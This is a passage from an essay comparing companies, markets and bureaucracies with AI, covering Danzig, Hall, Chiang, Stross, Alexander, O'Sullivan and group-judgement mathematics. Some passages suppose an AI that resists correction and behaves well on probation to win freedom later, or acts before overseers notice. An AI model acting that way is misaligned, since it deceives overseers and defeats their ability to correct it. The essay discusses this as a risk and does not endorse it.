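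The researchers also trained a small model on these puzzles, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it began to question itself and set views against each other more often. In another test, they first taught some copies of the model to imitate dialogues and others to imitate monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps of training with rewards, the dialogue copies solved about 38% of the puzzles and the monologue copies 28%. With a different small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

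Evans and colleagues found only a statistical link between conversation and accuracy in large models. Their experiments that changed a model's behaviour used small models and mostly simple arithmetic. This evidence supports a weaker claim than the one they make, which is that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems.

The surprise feature may also have helped for a reason that is not especially social. When the researchers strengthened it, the model checked its results about six more times per puzzle, and people working alone also say "oh, wait" when they notice a mistake. Randomly chosen conversational features helped much less, only about 4 percentage points more than randomly chosen features of other kinds. The study is good evidence that models reason better when they question themselves, but much weaker evidence that they do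 so as a group. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the model simulates a group or a single mind imagining a group.

Even if the reasoning is social, it happens inside one machine that one company controls. The simulated voices have no votes or separate interests, and they cannot resign. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that AI will have the safeguards of a human institution.

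### Using AI to make government more competent

If institutions and AI belong together, a natural next step is to use one to improve the other. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andrew Hall uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand the world, weigh trade-offs and act more effectively. He wants AI to inform voters and officials, and to give each citizen a tireless delegate that could follow school board meetings, apply for unclaimed benefits and comment on new regulations. He also wants binding rules on the companies that own the AI.

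Hall's own experiments show how far off this is. Agents that he gave dull, repetitive work were more likely to voice Marxist grievances, which is a problem because a delegate should keep its owner's values. AI advice on shareholder votes matched that of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse it. When Hall asked a group of agents to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and got almost nothing done. This result also counts against any easy version of institutional alignment, since agents with roles and rules can still produce a useless institution. Hall adds that a citizen's delegate might not faithfully pursue a complaint against the company that runs it.

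Farrell and Shalizi cite Hall among the writers who imagine that AI could bring about a new age of reason. This is a little unfair, since he says plainly that intelligence can't settle conflicts of values. Farrell and Shalizi hope for more modest gains. For example, a language model could translate between the jargons of the American armed services, whose different terms can cause serious coordination failures. It could also gather an agency's scattered records from across the country, so that officials can find information their own organisation already holds.

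They reject the idea that AI could replace bureaucracy altogether, because officials don't just carry out orders but also have to choose between aims that nobody has ranked. In the 1930s, for instance, the American Work Projects Administration had to balance stimulating the economy against getting immediate help to the unemployed. Software can't find the best balance until someone decides how much each aim matters, and that is a political decision. People who think AI could replace bureaucracy tend to see officials only as an unreliable means of passing a leader's orders on to the public.

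Officials would also adapt to the new tools. When China's leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, some of those officials manipulated the statistics. If the leaders relied on AI-written reports instead, officials could fill the files the AI reads with documents that made them look good.

Another of their objections applies to the proposal in the previous section to have language models summarise public opinion. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, which makes the models less reliable on rare cases. If ten thousand people comment on plans for a bridge, a model will probably report the common complaints about noise and traffic, but it may leave out the one engineer who noticed that the foundations are too shallow. Officials could reduce the risk by reading a sample of the comments themselves, but the sample would probably miss the engineer's comment too.

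### Where the likeness breaks down

Two systems can process information in the same way without being equally dangerous. For example, a guard dog and a burglar alarm both turn sounds into warnings, but the dog can also bite someone.

Danzig admits that speed is one difference. Societies took centuries to develop their controls on markets and bureaucracies, and he expects them to have much less time with machines. This difference especially weakens his comparison of AI with junior officials. Probation works partly because a new official handles a limited number of cases, so a supervisor can find a mistake before it affects many people. An AI system might repeat the mistake a million times before its first audit. A hundred copies of one model also share the same faults, unlike a hundred officials.

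Goals are a more serious difference. A market can ruin people, but it has no plan to do so and can't hide anything from an inspector. Bostrom worries about machines that do have goals and resist correction. Such a machine might behave perfectly on probation because it expected more freedom afterwards. Dishonest officials do the same, but they are generally no cleverer than their supervisors and usually accept dismissal. Writers who think that firms already pursue harmful goals would say this description is too favorable to institutions, but even if they are right, machines would be no safer.

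The likeness between institutions and AI also does not show that choosing between them is a false choice. Danzig compares markets and bureaucracies to knives and spoons, which suit different uses. He notes that even keen capitalists would not let a market decide whether someone qualifies for disability assistance. Societies already choose between markets and bureaucracies one task at a time. They could likewise keep AI out of some decisions, or refuse to build the most autonomous kinds, while using it freely elsewhere.

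### Regulating all three together

Defenders of the view can accept these objections and still argue that governments have to regulate the three systems together. Firms and agencies buy and use AI, so its effects depend on their incentives as well as on the software. Danzig describes Uber as a hybrid of this kind. Taiwan's rules for Uber covered fares and drivers as well as the app, and testing the app's software alone would not have addressed most of what people were arguing about.

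Regulators are part of the system too. Evans and colleagues doubt that the SEC can catch collusion between AI trading systems by hiring business graduates with spreadsheets. The agency would need its own AI, and someone would have to check that AI too. Evans and colleagues insist that people must keep roles in these institutions, but they expect most of the minds involved to be artificial. This raises the worry that human influence would shrink as AI filled more of the roles.

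The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly asks whether markets, governments or AI will control the other two. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from a question Danzig asked at a dinner, whether markets will keep disciplining the state or the state will discipline markets. O'Reilly answers that a Western government that alarms investors soon has to pay more to borrow, while China's ruling party has at least partly brought business under its control. He expects capital to adopt AI faster than governments do, which would strengthen the markets' hold on Western states. Danzig had reported in 2022 that machines initiated about three-quarters of American stock trades.

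O'Reilly also doubts that AI will make government more rational. He draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who showed that seventeenth- and eighteenth-century thinkers hoped commerce would tame the violent passions of princes. Markets did restrain rulers, but in O'Reilly's view they also gave the greatest merchants the power of princes. He thinks people who now trust AI to restrain both markets and states could be making the same bet.

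*The Third Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI, markets and states have no wants, and that everything depends on who designs them and for what purpose. But it also allows that autonomous agents may develop a logic that serves neither capital nor the state. If they do, rules about how banks and ministries use AI will not be enough, because a system could do harm inside the company that built it before any bank or ministry buys it. Governments would also need inspectors at the developers, with the power to stop work on a system before its release.

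## The view that organisations are already superhuman and harmful

Glen Weyl finds hope in the idea that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, and he wants people to build on what institutions can already do. Other writers find much the same idea alarming. They think large organisations, especially companies, already have far more power than any person and use it for ends that few people would choose.

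### Applying the warning about AI to organisations

Bostrom warned of a machine that makes itself ever cleverer in pursuit of goals nobody chose. The argument about organisations is the same warning with a company, state agency or political party in place of the machine. An organisation here includes its computers as well as its people.

The argument's first premise is that organisations have goals. Economists routinely treat a firm as if it had preferences, for instance by assuming that it ranks its options by profit.

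Organisations must also be good at reaching their goals. A drugstore chain can use loyalty cards to record what millions of customers buy, then use the patterns to set prices and stock shelves, which no individual could do. Sceptics point out that companies don't compose music or prove theorems as well as the best people do. Defenders reply that only skills that serve an organisation's goals should count. A drugstore chain doesn't need original music to reach its goals, and it could hire a composer if it did.

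The next premise is that organisations improve their own thinking. A profitable company can buy computers, hire analysts and pay for AI research, and some of these improvements make later ones easier. Suppose a software company's programmers track bugs using a program they wrote. If they improve that program, they can fix all their software faster, including the program itself.

Finally, an organisation's motives may be unlike a person's. A person who wants money usually also wants friends, sleep and a clear conscience, but a company's accounts record only the money. If all four premises hold, the warning about AI applies to organisations that exist today.

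The premise about goals is easy to grant but doesn't prove much, since one could also describe a river as preferring the lowest route to the sea. The premise about self-improvement is more doubtful, because sceptics argue that the gains shrink as companies grow. But the conclusion hardly depends on it, since a powerful company with the wrong aim can do great harm without ever becoming cleverer. Most of the argument therefore rests on the claim about motives, which is only that they *may* be alien. Finding out whether a particular organisation's motives are alien requires looking at the pressures on it.

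### Why greater capability could make things worse

Supporters of institutional intelligence want organisations to learn faster and use what their members know, but the methods they propose work just as well for bad goals. For example, a debt collection firm could adopt Kaizen. Managers would tell staff which letters bring in the most money, and staff would combine this with what they hear on the phone. They could discover that some people will pay debts they don't owe if a letter mentions their employer. The firm would become more capable in the way Weyl describes, and the public would be worse off.

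Supporters can reply that they want to strengthen governments and publics, not debt collectors. This helps only a little, because political parties compete to win elections, which is not the same as governing well. A better reply is that tools such as Polis can change an institution's goals as well as serve them, because they help people decide what to aim for. The argument is therefore strongest against reforms that only make an institution more effective, such as faster data analysis for a police force that already harasses a minority.

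Some people who accept the argument think researchers should practise on organisations before they try to control advanced AI. Companies and governments change slowly enough for people to study them, and their goals are fairly easy to understand. They argue that if nobody can make a company serve the public, there is little hope of making a much cleverer machine do so. But organisations are harder to control in at least one way, because they consist of people, who, unlike the parts of a computer, forget instructions, lie to each other and sometimes steal. Failure with companies would therefore be a bad sign for AI, but it wouldn't prove that controlling AI is hopeless.

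### Chiang's companies without insight

The best-known popular version of the view is *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), an essay for BuzzFeed News by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. It begins with Elon Musk's scenario of a strawberry-picking AI that keeps improving itself until it covers the Earth with strawberry fields, wiping out humanity as a side effect. Chiang argues that so many technologists find this believable because they already know technology start-ups, which behave the same way, trying to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors.

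Chiang mainly argues that companies lack "insight", the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. Most adults have at some point stepped back and asked whether what they were doing was a good idea. The strawberry-picking AI never does, and in Chiang's view neither do companies. The people who run them are capable of insight, but under capitalism they aren't rewarded for it and are expected to let the market decide what "good" means. Uber, one of his examples, wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and took the repayments directly from their earnings.

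Chiang thinks the urgent problem is the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He doesn't want to abolish capitalism, but he wants companies to recognise the consequences of their behaviour and to stop treating market share as a reason to ignore everything else. He later said, in 2021, that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism, according to The New York Times' *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*.

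In the 2017 essay, Chiang says people need to worry about how hard it is to run an online business without Google's services, not about Google's DeepMind research division. It is odd to separate the two, because the same company owns both and a dominant company can afford a great deal of research. Someone who fears Google's market power has a reason to care what DeepMind builds.

### Stross's slow AI

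Charlie Stross, another science fiction writer, made a similar comparison in his talk *Dude you broke the Future* at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. He called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844. In 1844, British law began to let anyone register a company for a fee. Founders had previously needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Stross compares employees to the cells of a body, because a company can replace any of them, even its chief executive, and carry on.

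Stross argues that every company has two goals. The overt goal is what the company says it does, such as making electric cars or selling life insurance. The implicit goal is to bring in revenue, because a company without it will go bust or be taken over by a competitor. Companies usually pursue revenue through their overt goal, but sometimes they try to change their surroundings so that money comes in regardless. Stross also argues that new technologies create political demands. Mass motoring, for example, needed filling stations and access to oil, and it led to jaywalking laws and new town planning rules.

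Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) attributes to both Stross and Chiang the idea that technology leaders project their fears about their own businesses onto computers. But Stross mainly uses the comparison between companies and AI for forecasting, looking to the history of companies for clues about how automated systems will behave. He rejects the singularity as something close to a religion and saw little sign in 2017 that human-like AI was coming soon.

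One of his own figures weakens the comparison between companies and Bostrom's paperclip machine, which would do everything it could to stay in existence. He says that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s but less than 20 by 2017, mostly because companies take each other over. If companies disappear this quickly, the lasting force is the competition between them, which removes those that earn too little.

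Chiang hopes that companies will recognise the consequences of their behaviour. But a company that gives up a profitable abuse may lose business to one that doesn't, so a law that binds all of them has a better chance of working.

Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, also attributes the harm to the system. He builds on Cosma Shalizi's suggestion that the real singularity happened about two centuries ago, when markets and bureaucracies grew too vast for anyone to understand. Farrell denies that these systems are intelligent or make choices, but says they can still ruin someone who loses a job when the economy changes, or whom an office puts in the wrong category. He includes democracy among them, since a majority can tyrannise everyone else. Moving power from companies to deliberating publics would therefore leave some of the problem in place. Farrell also thinks modern life is impossible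 without these systems, so his warning is a reason to study and reform them, not abolish them.

### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang within weeks. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Alexander, 2018) accepts much of Chiang's comparison. He describes companies and future AIs as "non-human optimizers", processes that push relentlessly towards one result and ignore most of what people value. Evolution pushes towards reproduction in this way, and politics towards electability. Facebook's employees all know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, he says, but the company has no incentive to act on this.

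Alexander argues that the likeness between organisations and AI is no reason to dismiss the danger from AI. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one.

He also rejects the psychological part of Chiang's essay. In his experience, amateur therapists often explain away real problems as projection. If a woman thinks her husband hates their children, they may tell her that she is the one who hates them, and then learn that he has been abusing them. Alexander traces the worry about AI to Bostrom, at Oxford, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and says that the technology industry became interested later. Technology executives took the idea from other people, so their personal failings can't explain it.

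Several readers commented that Alexander had misread the essay, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and took no side on AI. They are right about its main subject, but Chiang also writes that fears about AI, though probably genuine, need not reflect a real threat, and that they show technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. He uses the comparison to play down the danger, so Alexander's objection is fair.

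Other readers complained that Alexander never shows that AI is dangerous. He replied that he would answer a direct argument if Chiang made one. Chiang does begin to make one when he says that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet with strawberry fields is in nobody's interest. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a machine could realise this and carry on, because knowing what people want is different from having it as a goal. Chiang's own account of companies supports Bostrom, because if executives can see the harm while the company continues to do it, understanding is not enough to produce restraint.

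### Conduct that nobody chose

The comparison does support the claim that incentives can make an organisation do things that none of its members want. Imagine a streaming service that tests two versions of its cancellation page every month and keeps the one that loses fewer subscribers. One month a designer moves the button, and the next month a colleague adds a question asking why the customer is leaving. After two years it takes eleven clicks to cancel. Nobody intended to trap subscribers, and most of the staff would be furious to find such a page on another site. A machine trained to raise a single score could go wrong in much the same way.

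The two systems share a fault, but which is more dangerous also depends on what each can do and who can stop it. A company that tried to cover the Earth with strawberry fields would need farmers, drivers and guards to help starve their own families, and most of them would refuse. A machine that could do the work itself would not need their help. AI Impacts adds that fences and other physical barriers can confine people but are less likely to work on software. On the other hand, harmful companies already exist, while the machine in Bostrom's warning may never be built. Ranking the dangers requires evidence about how likely and how severe each one is, which the comparison does not provide.

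The two dangers can also make each other worse. Stross says companies keep employees only as long as those employees do their jobs more efficiently than software. As companies automate, fewer people are left who could refuse a harmful order. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that companies pursuing money are also the most likely to build very powerful AI. Their incentives would then affect which goals the AI has and how carefully anyone tests it.

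### O'Sullivan on who gains from the fear

Chiang considered whether technology companies talk about superintelligence to distract people from the companies' own actions. He decided they probably don't, partly because Mark Zuckerberg, who would gain from such a distraction, was fairly relaxed about AI. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, is much more suspicious. His December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power".

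In O'Sullivan's account, executives warn that AI could destroy humanity and then present their own companies as the only responsible builders. They use this supposed emergency to justify huge investments and light regulation. Meanwhile, the public hears less about the people existing systems already harm. He mentions Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their toilet breaks, and poorly paid moderators traumatised by watching videos of violence and abuse.

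O'Sullivan's best example is OpenAI in November 2023. The board tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them and Altman. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had opposed him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that the struggle was about profit and never about saving humanity. The episode is good evidence that a board can lose control of a company when the staff and the main investor side against it, but it is not evidence that advanced AI is safe. If advanced AI is dangerous, it is worrying for a company to build it when the board cannot dismiss the chief executive.

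The evidence that talk of superintelligence distracts governments is weaker. O'Sullivan says that President Biden's executive order on AI put its strongest duties on developers of very large models, and that a British taskforce concentrated on extreme risks. But President Trump had revoked that order in January 2025, and O'Sullivan notes that the European Union's AI Act also covers present harms. To prove his point, he would have to show that governments would have done more for warehouse workers without talk of superintelligence, even though companies resisted labour laws long before that talk began.

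Others share the complaint but do not think advanced AI is a fantasy. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, says fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political and economic dangers, but also argues that AI's impact could be unlike that of earlier automation. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* criticises the political left for failing to engage seriously with AI and so losing a chance to influence it.

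O'Sullivan grants that writers on superintelligence have clarified questions of control and long-term risk. Some of his remedies, such as making developers show that a system is safe before releasing it or agreeing on international limits to the most dangerous research, would also suit people who share Bostrom's fears. Others would give people outside a company or a police force a say in what it does. He wants citizens' assemblies with real authority over facial recognition, and points to unions that have pushed for the right to audit the software that manages their members. A union with that right could object to a warehouse target that injures workers, even if the target makes the warehouse more productive.

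## The view that organisations fall short of superintelligence

Scott Alexander accepted that companies resemble a dangerous AI but still thought AI was the greater threat. Other sceptics doubt the resemblance. They agree that a big company can do things no single person can, but only in certain kinds of work, whereas they expect a superintelligent machine to be far ahead in all kinds.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains, so sceptics only have to find a few broad and important ones in which a large organisation does about as well as a talented person. Showing what a machine would do in those domains is harder, because nobody has built a superintelligence. Sceptics can observe organisations, but their claims about machines rest on narrower systems and on what is known about computers in general.

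### Aircraft and board games

The best airliner Boeing can design is far better than the best one any of its engineers could design alone. Thousands of people can work on an airliner's wings, engines and electronics at the same time. Sceptics readily call companies superhuman at work that can be divided like this.

But the company's advantage is mostly breadth. Human specialists design the wing, and hiring more engine specialists won't make them better at wings. Colleagues do catch each other's mistakes, and the company can pay for tests that no engineer could afford. Even so, while the company knows many more things than any one person, it doesn't necessarily know each of them much more deeply than the best people do.

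Other work can barely be divided among people. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at the board game Go in 2010, when the best professionals still beat every computer, it probably couldn't have done much better than holding a tournament among its staff and sending the winner. Many decent players working together don't match one great player. Garry Kasparov, for instance, won a chess game against a large group of people playing together online.

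The Microsoft example is imaginary, but a few years later a real company, Google's DeepMind, set out to win at Go, and its program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Defenders of organisations can fairly claim this as a success, since they count an organisation's computers as part of it. But it doesn't help anyone who wants institutions to replace artificial minds, because the company got past the limits of its best player only by building a machine.

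Sceptics think that business strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design, and that companies often make worse decisions than their cleverest employee would. The comparison with Go probably goes too far, because both players can see the whole board, so a team has no information to pool. A company considering opening shops in Brazil doesn't know the taxes, the customers or its rivals' plans, and it can send different people to study each. A few managers still have to weigh the findings and decide, and that part is like Go.

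### Hiring the missing skill

Sceptics see the narrow range of most organisations as a reason not to call them general intelligences. A person can cook, comfort a friend, learn the flute and argue about politics, while most organisations do only a few things well. An oil company is better than nearly anyone at drilling wells, but it doesn't write novels or prove theorems.

The defenders' reply that only skills serving an organisation's goals should count is too lenient. By that standard a chess program would be fully intelligent, because its goal requires only one skill. A better measure of general intelligence is how well a system can acquire a new skill when it needs one. Organisations are good at this because they can hire people who already have the skill. The oil company could hire a flautist within a week, while an employee who had never played the flute would need years of lessons.

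Lack of range is therefore a weak objection, but for work that can't be divided among several people, hiring may only raise an organisation to the level of the best person it can find.

### Choosing among the ideas people have

A group can do somewhat better than its best hire by collecting ideas from many people and keeping the best one. As a simple model of how much this helps, suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. Everyone suggests one idea, and the group always picks the best.

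| People in the group | Average score of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

The group of 1,000 is clearly superhuman in this model, since one person would have an idea worth 165 only about once in 1,700 attempts. But the gains shrink as the group grows. Going from one person to ten adds 31 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 15. Each idea also still comes from a human being, so a group of any size can never choose one that no human could have, and sceptics see no such limit for a machine.

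Real groups do worse than the model. Colleagues with the same training tend to have the same ideas, so the thousandth suggestion will often repeat an earlier one. The people in charge also have to recognise the best idea, which is easy with a combination lock, because the right number opens it, but much harder with a rocket. Anyone can tell that a rocket that explodes was faulty, but finding the fault in the blueprints takes nearly as much skill as designing a rocket that works.

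A famous example is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee, which looked like a mistake to an expert commentator but did a great deal to win the game. A committee of Go masters would probably have voted the move down even if one of them had suggested it.

The example shows that experts can fail to recognise an excellent idea in advance. Organisations can partly get round this by trying things out. A clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. Experiments don't help much when there is only one chance or when failure would be ruinous, as when deciding whether to go to war.

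The model also leaves out how ideas build on one another. Einstein could hardly have reached general relativity without a kind of geometry that mathematicians had worked out decades earlier. A group can choose only among ideas that its members have, but belonging to the group helps them have better ones. The limit is therefore higher than the model implies, and it can rise over time.

### Errors that outsiders can predict

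Sceptics also ask whether outsiders can predict a system's mistakes. A superintelligence wouldn't have to know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star. But if a person could work out that its estimate would be 10% too high, the superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate. Its remaining errors should look random to anyone less capable.

The closest thing to this today is the price of a heavily traded share. Hardly anyone can repeatedly predict which big companies' shares will rise by 10% in the next month, though plenty of people think that a price is wrong. Companies' own beliefs fall well short of this standard. A company could improve them with an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. Few companies have one, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

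This is a convincing criticism of companies, but a stock market is also an institution, and it provides the best human example of beliefs that nobody can easily correct. Firms and ministries could copy it.

Machines may already be outperforming markets. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes meeting the founder of an AI forecasting start-up. He said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder said his was beating the stock market by 25%. The blogger believes them. Independent records would be better evidence, because founders have products to promote and people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

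If the claims are true, machines can find predictable errors in prices that human traders have missed. The machines' bets would also correct those errors, so market prices could remain the best forecasts, but only because machines were trading in the market.

### Plans that outsiders can improve

A system can have accurate beliefs and still make bad plans. An ordinary player should assume that a modern chess program's strange move is good, but nobody should trust a company's decisions that much. In the discussion below AI Impacts' article on human groups, a commenter points out that a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive or abandons a mistake that many investors had recognised for years.

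Investors sometimes welcome bad decisions, so a rising share price doesn't prove they were right. But the argument needs only some cases in which outsiders could see a better plan, and economic history has many.

Markets can't solve this problem as easily as they correct inaccurate beliefs. Investors who see the mistake can sell their shares, but most of them can't make the company stop. According to the same commenter, nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a market that would itself design a nuclear power plant so well that no one could propose a better design.

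A reply in the discussion objects that this kind of superiority is relative. A company may plan worse than the best human institution and still plan much better than the people it deals with. It doesn't help a tenant in a dispute with a large property company that other lawyers could have served the company better. The standard is also extremely high, and the commenter concedes that even chess programs fall short of it, because some of their strange moves really are mistakes. The argument shows that companies are not superintelligent, but they could still be harmful.

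### How far an organisation can improve itself

A company can change its rules, its software and its staff, but not the way its employees' brains work. Sceptics think this protects the world from a company that makes itself ever cleverer. They also say that companies hardly try, citing the lack of internal prediction markets, and that attempts at deeper reform tend to end in more bureaucracy.

The lack of prediction markets in firms is weak evidence, because such markets need money and many participants to work well, and a firm may reasonably decide that the benefit is too small. Both sides can agree that organisations improve themselves, so their dispute is about how far that improvement can go.

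History supports the sceptics. Competition gives every organisation a reason to try to become vastly more capable than its rivals, so if this were easy, one would probably have done it by now. But the usual argument for runaway improvement in AI is that a more intelligent system is better at making itself more intelligent. This reasoning doesn't depend on the system being software, so anyone who accepts it for AI but not for organisations has to explain why.

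*Superintelligence 5* lists advantages of digital minds from Bostrom's book that could explain why organisations fall short of superintelligence. Programmers can easily edit software without destroying the original and copy it as often as they like. A hospital that finds a better way to read X-rays has to retrain its radiologists and teach every new recruit, while an AI company could give the better method to every copy of its system overnight. Hardware can improve too, and Bostrom expects digital minds to have components ten million times faster than neurons.

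Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, better software could plausibly make progress faster and faster, even without better hardware. Forethought cites evidence that AI systems can beat human experts at some research tasks when both have two hours. But a research programme also includes choosing the right problems and pursuing them for months.

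The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a "local" intelligence explosion will happen. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of such an explosion, in which one AI system and a small team begin with tiny resources by world standards and then make a big innovation in the system's design. If Hanson is right and no single system pulls far ahead this way, AI might improve through the work of many companies that use each other's discoveries. An industry of people and machines would then be improving itself, which fits the view that institutions and AI form one system.

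### Speed

An organisation can complete more work in a year than any person, but it can't react faster than the people whose decisions it needs. Similarly, a parcel full of hard drives can carry far more data than a slow internet connection, but none of the data arrives until the parcel is delivered.

*Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference with the task of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who could think and act ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide suggests that a fast mind could do anything a comparable group could, at least as well. A group might still do better because its members often have different knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

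The argument from speed is the sceptics' strongest, because it depends only on how quickly people can read, talk and think. Organisations can respond quickly by automating, as when a bank's computer blocks a stolen card within a second. But that speed comes from a machine, and it helps only with events the bank has prepared for.

### Unity of purpose

People who work for the same company want different things. A manager might turn down a deal that would profit the company because it could send the manager to prison. Even if a company would benefit greatly from murdering a rival's chief executive, the people who arranged the murder would take most of the legal risk and receive only part of the gain. A machine could run many copies of itself with the same goal, and no copy would have a career or family to protect. The copies might not stay united, though, because their goals could diverge as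 they did different jobs and learned different things.

Human disagreement inside an organisation protects its members much better than it protects everyone else. Employees who refused to help cover the Earth with strawberry fields would be protecting themselves, so their refusal is limited comfort. Tobacco companies never had much trouble finding staff to sell a product that killed their customers.

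### Why weaker institutions are easier to check

The weaknesses that keep institutions from being superintelligent also make them easier to control. Companies act slowly enough that a government, which is also slow, can often pass a law or go to court in time. They are made up of people with separate interests, so a regulator can threaten the directors personally, and an unhappy employee can take documents to a newspaper. Their plans have to make sense to their own managers, so a competent inspector can usually understand them. They also have to deal with rivals, customers and officials who are as clever as their own staff.

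None of this would necessarily apply to a superintelligent machine. It might act before anyone noticed, or use a strategy no human had considered, and it might have no employees who could refuse to help.

The sceptics' case should therefore disappoint people who hope that institutions will match a superintelligent machine, but encourage those who mainly fear a machine that nobody can stop. The latter may gladly accept slower progress, in medicine for example, in return for institutions that others can correct. It would be difficult to have the full benefits of both speed and correction. A government that let ministers bypass the courts could respond to a crisis within hours, but it would also be much harder to stop when it was wrong.

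Some improvements don't involve this trade-off. A health ministry that receives reports of new infections a week earlier becomes more capable, and courts and voters can check it as easily as before. AI Impacts asks whether all controls on a group must limit its intelligence, or whether some keep working as the group becomes more intelligent. People who write constitutions assume that some do, because they try to bind future governments that will know far more than they do. But machine speed and perfect unity, which would bring an institution closest to superintelligence, would also remove much of what makes it easy to check.

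## How far a group can outperform its members

Sceptics doubt that a group can do much better than its best member at work that can't be divided. Supporters of institutional intelligence expect a well-organised group to do much better than any member could. Mathematicians have worked out some of the limits, and psychologists and economists have measured how real groups perform. Much depends on whether a group is compared with its average member or its best one, since groups often beat the average member but still do worse than the best.

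### Majority votes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet asked when a majority is more likely to be right than a single person. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of choosing correctly and that they vote independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If that probability is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows, and if it is below one half, the chance falls toward zero.

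If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same method works for larger groups.

| Independent voters | Majority is right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right, if each voter is right 45% of the time |
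|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

If 17 people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is about as reliable as an expert who is right 80% of the time. But when voters are each slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the majority of a group of 101 is right far less often than any one of them alone.

Real voters are rarely independent, because they read the same newspapers and listen to each other. Suppose that all 101 of the better voters copy a single newspaper half the time and decide independently the other half, and that the newspaper is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right in 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60% = 79% of cases. Adding voters barely helps, since even a million of them would reach only 80%, no better than seventeen people who always decided independently. An institution may improve its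 judgements more by protecting independence, for instance by having people write down their opinions before a meeting, than by inviting more people.

The theorem applies only when a question has a correct answer and that answer is on the ballot. It is little help in settling conflicts of values, which is much of what people use Polis for.

### Averages and the value of diversity

Many questions call for a number instead of a yes or no. Suppose an ox weighs 1,200 pounds and three people guess 1,100, 1,180 and 1,350. Their average is 1,210, which is closer than any single guess because the errors partly cancel.

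The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their variance, which measures how far the guesses spread around their own average. Here the three squared errors average about 10,967 and the variance is about 10,867, which leaves 100, the square of the group's 10-pound error. Because variance can't be negative, the squared error of the group's average is never larger than the average squared error of its members. It can still be larger than the best member's. If the guesses were 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400, the average would be 1,300, even though one member had guessed exactly right.

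Monkeys pool their judgements about who is strong, according to work by Jessica Flack of the Santa Fe Institute that Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) summarise in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*. Each monkey has seen only some of the group's fights, and it makes a visible gesture of submission to those it takes to be stronger. Together the gestures show who is strong more accurately than one monkey's judgement would. The monkeys can therefore avoid pointless fights, and the few that clearly dominate can break up quarrels among the rest.

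Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed in 2004 that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the most able ones. Their computer model works like a search for the best fishing spot around a lake. The lake has 2,000 spots in a ring, each with a random value from 0 to 100. Each angler has their own three step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 11. They check the spots that many places ahead, move whenever one is better, and stop when none is. An angler's ability is the average value of the spots where they stop. In a group, each angler starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when nobody can find a better spot.

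Groups of the ten best anglers averaged about 92.6, while groups of ten picked at random averaged about 94.5. The best anglers tended to have similar rules and so got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a random group from a large enough pool will almost certainly beat a group of its best members.

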